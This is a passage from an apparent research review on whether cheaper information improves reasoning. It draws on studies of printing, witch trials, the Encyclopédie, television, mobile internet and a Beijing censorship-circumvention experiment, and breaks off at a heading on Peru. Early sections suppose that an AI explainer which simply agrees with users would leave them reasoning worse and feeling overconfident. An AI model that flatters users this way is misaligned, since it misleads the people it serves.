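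*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that learners are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. Following a clear explanation feels much like being able to give it. An AI that only explains might therefore leave users more confident than they should be, while one that asked them to explain the idea back would be giving them the same task Rozenblit and Keil gave their participants.

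Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. This complicates the usual account, in which people discover a particular gap in their knowledge when they try to explain something and fail. They may just become more modest about their knowledge in general. That modesty doesn't teach them how anything works, but it removes one reason for not finding out, which is the belief that they already understand.

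### Reasoning alone and in discussion

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that psychologists have been wrong about what reasoning is for. In this account, people evolved the ability mainly to persuade others and to judge their attempts at persuasion. A person making a case looks for points in its favour. This is a poor way to find the truth alone, but it can work well in a group, where other people have motives for finding the weak points.

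Their most striking evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people pick A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but 80% did in group experiments.

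Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members started with, because copying the cleverest member cannot explain all of the groups' successes. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, only about 41% of groups of five will contain such a person (1 − 0.9⁵). Mercier and Sperber add that, according to transcripts, most people changed their minds only when the arguments had thoroughly convinced them.

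They also report that paying people for correct answers generally does not improve their reasoning, on this puzzle or others. This is a problem for Downs and Caplan, because it suggests that higher stakes would make people try harder but not reason much better.

These findings can hold even if Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary claim, which is much harder to test, is wrong. A more practical worry is that the puzzle has a right answer that anyone can check once somebody explains it, which is true of few arguments about tariffs. Discussion also depends on disagreement to improve reasoning. When everyone in a group already agrees, members give each other more reasons for the shared view, nobody criticises those reasons, and the group tends to become more extreme.

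According to this theory, people who search the web alone are poorly placed to reason well, because they look for support for their views, find it, and hear no objections. Talking with an AI might resemble a good discussion if the AI raised objections, but if the AI went along with whatever they said, the conversation would be more like one in a group where everyone agrees.

### Who gains most from new information

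Cheaper information may teach everyone something but teach some people more than others. In 1970, Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that as the mass media supply more information, people of higher social status, especially the better educated, learn it faster, so the gap between them and everyone else grows. They thought that educated people read more easily, already know more of the background to a news story, and have more friends who discuss the news.

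Suppose an article contains ten new facts about interest rates. A reader who knows what a central bank does might remember six of them, and a reader who doesn't might remember two. Both know more than before, but the gap between them has grown by four facts. If the topic stays in the news long enough, the gap could close, because the better-informed reader runs out of new facts to learn.

The long-run surveys only partly fit this hypothesis. In Pew's comparison, the gap in scores between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education grew from 39 points in 1989 to 44 in 2007. But both groups' scores fell, whereas Tichenor and his colleagues expected everyone to gain knowledge. Changes in who belonged to each group could also have widened the gap.

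A personal explainer could start from what each person knows, and tell the second reader what a central bank does before mentioning interest rates. If he uses it, that would remove one cause of the gap. But the gap will still grow if most of the explainer's users were already reading about interest rates.

### What each theory predicts

Most of these theorists were not writing about AI, so the last column extends their reasoning to a case they did not discuss.

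| Theory | If information becomes free | If a patient, personal explainer becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | Little change, because learning still takes time | Some gain where it saves people hours on something useful to them; almost none for voting |
| Scarce attention | Possibly worse, as more sources compete for the same hours | Better if it saves people from sorting through sources; otherwise one more distraction |
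| Cheap false beliefs | Beliefs that people enjoy survive | Little change until mistakes cost the believer something |
| Motivated reasoning | Each side finds more support for its views | Limited change on divisive topics; more on the rest |
| Lack of effort | Little change, because people don't look closely | Fewer mistakes while using it; perhaps no better reasoning without it |
| Illusion of understanding | More overconfidence | More overconfidence if it only explains; less if it asks people to explain |
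| Argumentative theory | Little change for people who search alone | Better reasoning if it raises objections; worse if it just agrees |
| Knowledge gap | Everyone gains, but the well informed gain most | A smaller gap if the least informed use it; a larger one if they don't |

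## City records from the first centuries of printing

Printing made information cheaper faster than any earlier invention had. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 the real price of books in Europe had fallen by two-thirds. Nobody tested how well people reasoned before and after printing arrived, so researchers have looked for its effects in surviving records of population, witch trials and the sales of an encyclopaedia across hundreds of cities.

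### How printing cities grew

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities where printers had set up a press by 1500 with cities where they had not. Between 1500 and 1600, the printing cities' growth rate was 60% higher than that of otherwise similar cities. His basic estimate implies that a city with a press was about 21% larger in 1600 than it would have been without one. The printing cities had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500.

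But printers chose where to settle, and they may have picked places that were about to prosper anyway. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as a natural experiment. Casting metal type required a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony. The mix was a trade secret, with no known published instructions until 1540, and most early printers had learned it in Mainz or from someone who had. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get an early press, whatever its prospects. Cities near Mainz were no larger than others in 1500 and no more likely to have a university. They had not grown significantly faster than other cities in the previous century, but they did grow significantly faster after 1500.

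The calculation resembles the one for the American tutoring trial, in which researchers divided the effect of the offer by the gap in attendance. Each time the distance from Mainz nearly tripled, a city's chance of having an early press fell by about 6 percentage points, and its growth over the next century fell by about 3%. If distance mattered only because of printing, a press must have added about 50% (3 divided by 0.06). The exact calculation, which uses unrounded figures and a logarithmic scale, gives 78%. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's size, so the conclusion that printing helped cities grow is much safer than any estimate of how much.

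Dittmar thinks printing helped cities mainly through commerce. The first known printed mathematics text, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. Teachers used books like it in city schools and private lessons to take students through problems about currency conversion, interest and the division of profits. By 1550, printers had produced hundreds of merchants' manuals. Some explained double-entry bookkeeping, a system that records every transaction twice so that mistakes show up. Some also contained tables of interest and tariffs, which let a merchant look up an answer without knowing how to calculate it.

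The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since nobody recorded who read the manuals or what they did afterwards. But the explanation fits the pattern of growth. Ports had the most to gain from better commercial methods, and ports with early presses grew far faster than other ports. In cities without a port, the advantage of having an early press was small enough to be due to chance. However, only 16 of the ports in this comparison had an early press.

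A local press had advantages over buying books from elsewhere. Books were heavy and damp ruined them, and carrying them about 360 kilometres could add 20% to the price. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together, so some of a press's benefit to its city may have come from conversation rather than reading.

Print could greatly help a determined person. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered penniless across Europe and began his formal schooling at 18. At one of his schools, nine teachers lectured at once in the same room, and the students had to take down each text by dictation because none of them had a printed book. He later worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a professor and a printer. Most people who could have bought the same books did not educate themselves this way.

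City growth is also a poor measure of reasoning. Early modern cities had more deaths than births, so they grew by attracting migrants. If a few hundred merchants learned to calculate interest and made money, workers would have moved in whether or not anyone else in the city reasoned better. Economists have found no sign that printing raised productivity or income per person across whole economies. Dittmar argues that economy-wide figures are too coarse to show what happened in particular cities. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a benefit is local.

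The benefit was also uneven. In Germany, where printing began, the early printing cities grew more slowly than the others between 1500 and 1800. Many of them suffered in the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which was partly a war between Catholics and Protestants. Dittmar warns against treating this as bad luck unrelated to printing, because printed pamphlets had been critical in spreading the Reformation. Condorcet, who hoped that the press would favour truth, had also noticed the war's massacres.

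### Printed manuals for witch-hunters

Between 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. The timing is puzzling, because people had believed in witches for centuries and medieval authorities had mostly left suspected witches alone. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao argue that printing is part of the explanation.

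In the fifteenth century, some theologians developed a theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, set it out in 1487 in *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Evil-Doers") and added practical instructions for investigating and convicting suspects. Witch-hunting manuals urged town judges to hold trials themselves, and defended the use of torture, hearsay and indefinite detention. The *Malleus* carried endorsements from a university's theologians, a papal bull and an imperial decree, which made it look respectable. Printers in nine cities had published 28 editions by 1650, while most books of the period had only one.

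Doten-Snitker and colleagues collected records on 553 Central European cities from 1400 to 1679, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. They estimated what made a city more likely to hold its first trial in a given year, and included several rival explanations in the same calculation.

| Explanation | What they measured | How it related to a city's first trial |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas in print | Editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years | Odds about 30% higher when there were 2.8 editions rather than the average 1.1 |
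| Example of neighbours | People tried nearby in the previous ten years | Odds about 3.4 times as high for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Bad harvests | Unusual temperature or rainfall in the last growing season | No clear relationship |
| Weak states | Whether the city governed itself | Free and imperial cities had nearly five times the odds, but members of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance, had less than a fifth |
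| Religious rivalry | Battles between Catholics and Protestants in the previous ten years | Odds higher after more battles overall, but lower in cities close to them |

A city that had not yet held a witch trial had roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding its first in any given year, so a 30% increase would raise this to about 1.3 in a thousand. The 30% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 3% to 73%. Adding nine other witch-hunting manuals to the count did not change the results.

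The evidence about the *Malleus* has a more serious weakness. In any given year, the number of recent editions is the same for every city, so the 30% figure compares periods when printers were producing the book with periods when they weren't. Anything else that made Central Europe more fearful in those periods could produce the same result. If the book was responsible, one might expect cities near its printers to start trials sooner, but Doten-Snitker and colleagues found no such relationship. They reply that books are easy to transport, and that they know where the copies were printed but not where buyers took them.

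Demand for witch-hunting may also have led printers to publish the book. Only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489, so local demand probably doesn't explain the printing. But printers could have sold it to customers elsewhere.

The evidence that cities copied their neighbours is stronger, because it compares cities in the same year. Some cases also show how books and personal example worked together. In 1484, before the *Malleus* was written, a chaplain in Ravensburg invited Kramer to help investigate women accused of causing bad weather and plague. The court executed two of them. The chaplain then got a better post in a nearby town and promoted a hunt that killed dozens more. Once the book was out, a judge could learn Kramer's methods without meeting him. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489, and the authorities in Trier explicitly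 used it to justify trials in the 1580s.

Printing probably helped the trials spread, though it started neither the theory nor the trials, and nobody can say how many trials there would have been without it. The officials who put the theory into practice were literate and among the best-informed people in their towns. The method for weighing evidence that they learned from these manuals was terrible.

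### Subscribers to the Encyclopédie

Three centuries after Gutenberg, the French writers Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert tried to put all human knowledge into one work, the *Encyclopédie*. A publisher's secret list records where booksellers in France sold 7,081 subscriptions to a cheaper edition, published between 1777 and 1779. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used this list to separate two things that people often confuse, how many people in a place could read and how many belonged to an elite interested in science and technology.

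Even the cheaper edition cost about half a year's wages for a carpenter. Of the 137 subscribers on a surviving list from Besançon, half were clergy or nobles, and 17% were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. Other people could hear it at public readings in coffeehouses and libraries, but few could afford a copy.

French industry began to grow around 1750. Over the next hundred years, cities with subscribers grew by about 67%, compared with 32% for cities of similar size without any. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster still. Between 1700 and 1750, the difference had been much smaller and could have been due to chance.

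Squicciarini and Voigtländer also measured literacy, using the share of men who could sign their wedding certificates, but found that it was unrelated to the number of *Encyclopédie* subscribers and did not predict city growth. Soldiers were taller where literacy was higher, which suggests better living standards, although richer areas may just have been able to afford more schooling. Total book sales by one of the *Encyclopédie*'s publishers did not predict growth either. Most of those sales were literature, history and religion, and less than 5% were science, mathematics or engineering.

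A survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847 suggests how the elite may have mattered. Firms in innovative industries were more productive in places where there had been more subscribers, but firms in older industries were not. In Mulhouse, for example, the chemist Daniel Dollfus-Ausset made major improvements in bleaching while running his own textile firm. He could use new discoveries because he understood the chemistry and owned a factory where he could try them.

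Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* as a sign of where scientifically minded people already lived. They say the book did not create the local knowledge, and their findings don't show that buying it made a city grow. Cities that had a scientific society before 1750 later had almost four times as many subscribers per person as other cities. Subscribers also had money to invest. Wealth probably isn't the whole explanation, since cities in areas with many noble families did not grow faster unless they also had many subscribers. But people with both money and knowledge were in the best position to gain.

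This is close to what the knowledge-gap hypothesis predicts. The *Encyclopédie* was meant for everyone in principle, but the people who could do the most with it were already well informed. The growth associated with it is also weak evidence of how they reasoned outside their work.

### Whether print made books trustworthy

Cheap books do little for readers who cannot tell which ones to believe. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing had made knowledge more reliable. Scribes introduced new mistakes whenever they copied a text, so errors tended to accumulate. Printers could make hundreds of matching copies, which later scholars could correct and build on instead of hunting for scattered fragments. Eisenstein called the fixity of printed texts "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted on the website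 A Working Library).

Adrian Johns, another historian, replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less dependable. His short companion piece, *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, explains that printers felt free to interpret an author's words, so authors had to supervise the work if they wanted to control the result. Around 1525, pirates were printing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. History News Network gives another of Johns's examples, a pirated *Hamlet* with the line "To be or not to be, Aye, there's the point."

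Johns argues that people had to make print trustworthy. Printers supported government licensing because it kept their trade stable. When England abolished licensing in 1695, the uproar led to copyright law, which helped distinguish authorised books from pirated ones. Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early books, defends Eisenstein's main claim that printing had revolutionary effects, though he writes that most specialists think Johns has discredited her thesis.

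The two views can be combined. In 1631, the king's printer in London left out the word "not" and published a Bible that commanded readers to commit adultery. Critics could point to the mistake because it was in print, as Eisenstein would expect. But it took an archbishop to get the printer punished, with a heavy fine, which is closer to the world Johns describes.

A book can be copied accurately and approved by officials and still be wrong. The *Malleus* kept its theory intact through 28 editions, with endorsements from the authorities readers trusted most. Reliable copying and respected institutions help only if somebody checks the claims. A merchant who learned a bad method of bookkeeping would soon find that his accounts didn't balance, but a judge who tortured a suspect got a confession, which seemed to prove the manual right.

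The city records therefore give little evidence that cheap books made people reason better in general. Practical manuals spread both useful skills and murderous ideas. People benefited most clearly from print when their schools, trades or learned societies gave them a reason to use what they read and a way to find out when it was wrong.

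## Places reached earlier or later by radio, television and the internet

Researchers can study broadcasting more reliably than early printing, because hills and distance partly decided who received a signal. Cable and mobile networks also took years to reach everyone, so similar towns often got the same medium years apart. By the time these media spread, governments were also keeping records of school progress, test scores and votes.

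Some of these studies use difference-in-differences but compare age groups instead of years. If children who were four when a programme began went on to do better at school than those who were already ten, and this gap appeared only where the signal was clear, the programme probably helped.

Several things can make this comparison misleading. Broadcasters usually reach big, rich towns first, and people there may already vote differently or have better schools. Something else that helps children, such as free preschool, might arrive in the same places in the same years. People also move, and a census may show where adults live now but not where they watched television as children. Unless researchers know who watched, they can measure only the effect of having television available, not the effect of watching it.

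### Television that taught

*Sesame Street*, an American programme designed to prepare poor children for school, first aired in November 1969. Kearney and Levine (2016) regard it as the first massive open online course, or MOOC, and estimate in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* that about 65% of households could receive it. Many stations showed it on ultra-high frequencies (UHF), which hills and buildings block more easily than lower ones, and only 54% of homes with a television had a set that could pick up UHF. Regulators had assigned the frequencies years earlier, so whether a child could watch had little to do with how much her parents cared about learning.

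Kearney and Levine used the 1980 census to see whether pupils were in the normal grade for their age, since American schools often hold back children who struggle. They compared children who were preschool age in 1969 with slightly older ones, in counties with better and worse reception. Going from typical weak reception to typical strong reception raised the share of children in the right grade by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of pupils were behind, so this reduced their number by roughly 16%. A simpler comparison gave a gain of 1.5 to 2 points overall, but about 3 points in counties where many adults had not finished high school.

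It is unclear whether the benefit lasted. Children with better reception were no more likely to finish high school or go to college. In their thirties, they were about one percentage point more likely to have a job and earned about 0.9% more, but these estimates are imprecise. Kearney and Levine calculate that the early progress at school should raise wages by roughly this much, so the benefit may have lasted but been too small to detect reliably.

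These figures describe the effect of being able to receive the programme. A randomised trial came closer to measuring the effect of watching it. In the first year, researchers encouraged some families to watch, but so many of the other families watched too that the comparison failed. In the second year, they went to two cities where most poor families couldn't receive the programme, and gave a randomly chosen group cable television or a UHF converter. On a vocabulary test with a standard deviation of 15 points, children in this group gained 1.7 points and the others lost 3.7, a difference of 0.36 SD. The researchers also encouraged the group with cable or converters to watch, which may have made parents pay more attention to learning in general.

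*Sesame Street* also reached an unusually large share of children. In *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Kearney says that nearly 90% of children in some disadvantaged neighbourhoods watched it. She doubts that any single show could have such a large effect today, because none draws as large a share of the audience.

Mexico went further and built schools around television. In a telesecundaria, a lower secondary school for pupils aged about 12 to 15, a typical lesson has 15 minutes of broadcast followed by 35 minutes of classwork. One teacher covers every subject, so these schools cost about half as much per pupil as ordinary ones. Mexico opened about 13,000 of them between 1980 and 2000.

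In *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*, Fabregas and Navarro-Sola (2025) studied municipalities that went from having few of these schools to having many. They compared people who were young enough to attend when this happened with people who were already too old, and used municipalities that never made the change as a further comparison. The younger people were 8 percentage points more likely to finish lower secondary school and had 0.4 more years of schooling. As adults, they earned 8% more per hour. Municipalities made the change in different years, which can distort the usual difference-in-differences calculation, but a newer method designed for this problem supported the results. The 2010 census didn't record municipality of birth, so Fabregas and Navarro-Sola used where people lived as adults. Their checks suggest that migration is unlikely to explain the gains.

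These gains lasted, but most of the pupils would otherwise have been out of school. The study therefore compares being taught by television and a teacher with not being in school at all. Each extra year in these schools raised earnings about as much as an extra year in an ordinary school. The schools increased monthly incomes about three times as much in areas with varied local economies as in rural ones, probably because those areas had more jobs where people could use what they had learned.

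Whether pupils learned as much as they would have in an ordinary school is a different question, and critics thought they didn't. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico's answer to tight school budgets* quoted the education scholar Annette Santos del Real, who concluded from standardised tests that telesecundaria pupils were learning little. But Borghesan and Vasey, in *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*, followed one group of pupils from the last year of primary school and found that those who went to telesecundarias had started far behind:

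| School year | Telesecundaria pupils' average maths score, compared with other pupils | Spanish score |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 (before they enrolled) | 47 points lower | 51 points lower |
| Grade 7 | 7 points lower | 19 points lower |
| Grade 8 | 17 points higher | 10 points lower |
| Grade 9 | 28 points higher | 8 points lower |

Pupils might have caught up for other reasons, so Borghesan and Vasey also estimated the effect using how much closer a child's primary school was to a telesecundaria than to an ordinary secondary school. They estimate that a year in a telesecundaria instead of an ordinary school would raise the average pupil's score by 0.36 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Spanish. The pupils most likely to attend gained less. The method assumes that families living near a telesecundaria did not differ in some other way that affected their children's progress.

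Borghesan and Vasey point out that distance education is likely to work best where ordinary teaching is poor, and that teachers in developing countries are often absent. This may explain how a broadcast could teach better than a specialist teacher in the classroom. The broadcasts also came with a study guide, homework and an adult who could answer questions, so the results do not show that children would learn as much from watching the same programmes at home.

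### Television that entertained

In Italy, the state had a monopoly on television until 1976. Silvio Berlusconi then built a private network, later called Mediaset, largely by buying local stations. About half the population could receive it with a good signal in 1985, and nearly everyone could by 1990. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) used old television listings to find that light entertainment and films filled about 90% of Mediaset's airtime. Mediaset had no newscasts until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to educational programmes.

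Durante and colleagues compared towns in the same small area whose signals differed because of the shape of the surrounding hills. Without any adjustments, a signal stronger by one standard deviation went with a 2.85-point higher vote share for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, in 1994, when he first ran for office. Comparing towns within the same area and adjusting for income and schooling reduced the difference to 0.85 points, so about 70% of the raw difference came from something other than early access to the channels. The smaller figure is much more credible because signal strength in 1985 did not predict how these towns voted before Berlusconi entered politics. The difference lasted for five elections, until 2008.

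In surveys, Durante and colleagues found the effect only among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the ages at which Italians watched the most television. It was about 8 percentage points in the younger group and 10 in the older, much larger than the average. Those exposed as children did worse on numeracy and literacy tests as adults and were less interested in politics. The older viewers had become attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced newscasts biased towards Berlusconi.

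A vote for Forza Italia is not evidence of bad reasoning, and the older viewers may have reasoned as well as ever from slanted news. The test scores are better evidence that the children's skills changed, but it is less certain that this explains how they voted. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose instead that the programmes promoted particular values, which could change people's votes without weakening their arithmetic.

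Norwegian evidence also suggests that entertainment can harm children's skills. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, used the uneven spread of cable television across municipalities and found that boys with more exposure to commercial channels had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. They found no effect on girls' graduation. Cognitive tests come closer to measuring reasoning than votes or school grades do. Cable television, unlike the web, spread early enough to have contributed to the fall in Norwegian test scores from the mid-1990s, though this study can't show how much of that fall cable explains.

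American preschoolers did not suffer in the same way. Television came to some American cities years before others, partly because regulators stopped granting new station licences for several years after the Second World War. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) combined this timing with test scores from 1965. The data cover more than 300,000 students aged 11, 14 and 17 (Tonn, 2006, *Television and Achievement*). Each extra year of television before school age raised later scores by an estimated 0.02 SD. This effect is tiny and could be zero, but the results rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD per year.

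The difference between America and the other two countries more likely comes from what television replaced. Better programmes can't explain it, since American children's television before *Sesame Street* was largely cartoons and puppets. Italian and Norwegian children already had a public broadcaster, so the commercial channels mostly added entertainment, which took time from other things. Hernæs and colleagues think it crowded out more stimulating activities, and their estimates suggest that boys from educated families lost the most. Those boys probably had the most books and conversation to give up. In the American study, the benefits for reading and general knowledge were largest among groups such as children from homes where English was not the main language. Even cartoons may have given these children more English than they would otherwise have heard.

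### More channels and the gap in political knowledge

Adults also choose what to watch, and this may explain why American political knowledge stayed flat as news became abundant. *From Low Choice to High Choice* (Prior, 2014) describes viewers in the era of only three or four channels as a "captive" audience. If every channel showed the news at half past six, people who wanted to watch television at that hour watched the news and picked up some politics while waiting for a comedy. Cable let them watch a comedy at that hour instead of the news.

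In *News vs. Entertainment*, Prior used a survey of 2,358 Americans to measure how much they preferred news or entertainment. He found that this preference predicted political knowledge and voting better among people with more media choice. Cable television and the internet widened the gap in knowledge and voting between people who prefer news and those who prefer entertainment.

A made-up example shows how this could leave the average unchanged. Suppose half the public likes news and scores 6 out of 10 on a political quiz, while the other half prefers entertainment and scores 5. After cable arrives, the first group watches news all day and scores 7, and the second group stops watching it and scores 4. The average is still 5.5, but the gap has grown from one point to three. The knowledge-gap hypothesis holds that everyone learns more and educated people learn fastest, whereas Prior argues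 that the gap depends on taste and that some people end up knowing less than before.

This evidence is weaker than that from the television studies because people chose whether to pay for cable, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen) describes the general claim as often stated but disputed. Still, the mechanism is plausible. An entertainment fan with three channels had far less political information available than one with the internet, but may have absorbed more of it.

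### Mobile internet and opinions of government

The largest study of internet access shows that people learn from it. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for comfortable web browsing, with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people's approval of their government fell as 3G reached their region. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government censored newspapers and television. This suggests that people were reacting to what they learned online, because a general gloom caused by phones would probably not have depended so much on censorship.

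People's opinions also seem to have changed with the facts. The Panama Papers, leaked in 2016, exposed the offshore companies of politicians and other rich people around the world. Guriev and colleagues found that such revelations made people in regions with 3G perceive more corruption. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G made governments more popular.

Someone who learns from her phone that a minister has hidden money abroad has a more accurate belief about him. But she needs to reason well to decide what follows from it, such as whether his party is worse than the others or whether a newcomer who promises to replace them all would steal less. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as mobile internet spread, and among opposition parties only the populists gained votes. Voters may have had good reasons for preferring the populists, or they may have moved too quickly from one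 scandal to distrust of the whole establishment. The data on approval and votes are consistent with both explanations, so the study gives good evidence that people learned but almost none about how well they reasoned.

### Home broadband and school results

In England, researchers have studied home internet by comparing close neighbours. Each telephone exchange serves a particular area, so neighbours on either side of a boundary can have quite different connection speeds. Montalban, Sanchis-Guarner and Weinhardt estimate that an extra megabit per second raised pupils' test scores by 1.37 percentile ranks, or about 0.05 SD. The tests were national ones taken at age 14 between 2005 and 2008, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Home Broadband and Human Capital Formation* (Sanchis-Guarner, Montalbán and Weinhardt, 2021).

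However, *ICT and Education*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used more than 20,000 of these boundaries and found that even large differences in speed had no effect on attainment. Its estimate was precise, so a small sample can't explain the disagreement. It is therefore doubtful that faster internet helps the average pupil.

Even in the positive study, most of the benefit went to high-ability pupils and to those not poor enough to qualify for free school meals. Montalban and colleagues attribute the gains to more use of the internet for education, but a fast connection also makes it easier to play games.

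Navarro-Sola, who co-wrote the telesecundaria study, also co-edited a review of educational technology in poorer countries. According to IIES's summary of the review, *EdTech boosts learning only when paired with strong pedagogy* (2025), a technology's effect depends on how people use it, what it delivers and what it replaces. In richer countries, television helped American preschoolers keep up at school but lowered Norwegian boys' test scores, which would be hard to explain if television itself determined the result.

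## Experiments that gave people computers, internet access or uncensored news

The most direct tests of what access does come from a few experiments in which researchers randomly chose some people to receive a computer, an internet connection or uncensored news, and compared them with people who got nothing. The studies of broadcasting and broadband approximated random assignment by using differences in access caused by hills, licence rules and telephone boundaries.

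### Uncensored news for students in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube, the BBC and the New York Times, with a system known as the Great Firewall. In 2015, people could get round it without much difficulty using any of more than a dozen tools, which were free or cost up to $25 a month, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. Either the small cost and inconvenience put people off, or most people had little interest in the blocked sites.

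Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already had a tool for getting around internet censorship, and randomly gave about two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools. It took less than a minute to set up and then worked by itself. Chen and Yang told the students that the tool logged their visits to foreign websites, and used the anonymous logs to see what they read.

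Only 55% of the students who got the tool and nothing else ever activated it. At the same time, the researchers gave 100 students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86% activated it within a week, so the lower uptake of the tool wasn't because students ignore free offers. About a quarter of those who activated the censorship tool then hardly used it. Fewer than 5% of the active users, or fewer than one in fifty of the students who had received the tool, visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter took up about half of the time active users spent on foreign sites.

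These students may have been less interested than average, since Chen and Yang had excluded those who had already bought a tool. But they attended elite universities, and nearly all of them knew that the government censored the internet.

Chen and Yang also randomly chose some of the students with the tool to receive four months of newsletters encouraging them to read blocked news sites. For the first two months, the newsletters introduced the sites and explained that they often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese outlets. This had no visible effect on what students read. For the next two months, the newsletters contained quizzes, and students earned $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Among students who had activated the tool, time spent on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6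 minutes a week.

The payments then stopped, but the students kept reading for the remaining year of the experiment. They read most in weeks when the site had the most news that Chinese outlets would not report. In the week of the Panama Papers leak, they spent more than twice as long on the site as usual. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, while under 1% of the students without access bought one when offered the same price.

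So most students lacked interest rather than access, and their interest was easy to raise. Fear was probably not the main obstacle, since $2.50 is unlikely to persuade anyone to take a serious political risk. Rational ignorance doesn't fully explain the result either, because people who had correctly judged that the news wasn't worth their time should have stopped reading when the payments stopped. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated foreign news until they tried it. At the start, students who already had a tool expected to learn more from foreign outlets than the others did, and the encouraged students' expectations rose after they read some foreign news. Chen and Yang acknowledge that habit could also explain part of the lasting increase.

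Yang's experiment suggests that telling people where to look is not enough, because the first newsletters did this and the students didn't look there. Yet in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), he concludes, "We need to tell people where to look."

### What the students learned and believed

The encouraged students learned a good deal. On seven quiz questions about recent events that neither Chinese media nor the newsletters had covered, they got about 0.9 more right than students without access. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered, so the difference came from the foreign news and not from a general interest in current affairs. They were also more likely to have heard of earlier protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere. Hardly anyone said they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up to catch bluffing.

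Their opinions changed too. Trust in the central government fell by 21%, and the share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose from 21% to about 35%. The students were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Another group received the newsletters without the tool, and their answers hardly differed from those of students who got neither, so the newsletters alone can't explain the changes.

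It is less clear that the new beliefs were more accurate. The researchers asked students to predict where the Shanghai stock index would finish in 2017, and paid them up to $3 extra for being close. The encouraged students' average guess was 3,046, about 260 points below the actual finish of 3,307. The average guess of students who had not read the foreign news was 317 points higher, and so only about 60 points too high. The encouraged students also became more optimistic about American growth, which took their predictions further from the true figure. Their confidence in their predictions barely changed.

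The results illustrate how people can learn more facts without forming more accurate beliefs. A newspaper that mostly reports what the Chinese media leave out will report a lot of bad news about China, and a reader who doesn't allow for this will become too pessimistic. Chen and Yang didn't measure whether the students allowed for it. One year's stock market is also a poor test of anyone's judgment, because a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong. And the students may have been right to think that their government was hiding bad news.

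The effects were largest among students who knew least at the start and among those from poorer families. The knowledge-gap hypothesis predicts the opposite, but Chen and Yang compared many subgroups and advise caution about the differences. In their experiment, students received the encouragement whether or not they were already interested in politics.

Information also spread slowly between students. If a student knew about a censored event from reading foreign news, each roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used this figure to estimate that giving all students the tool alone would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by 3 percentage points, while giving them both the tool and the encouragement would raise it to 98%. The second estimate assumes that the government wouldn't respond, which seems unlikely.

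### Laptops and home internet in Peru

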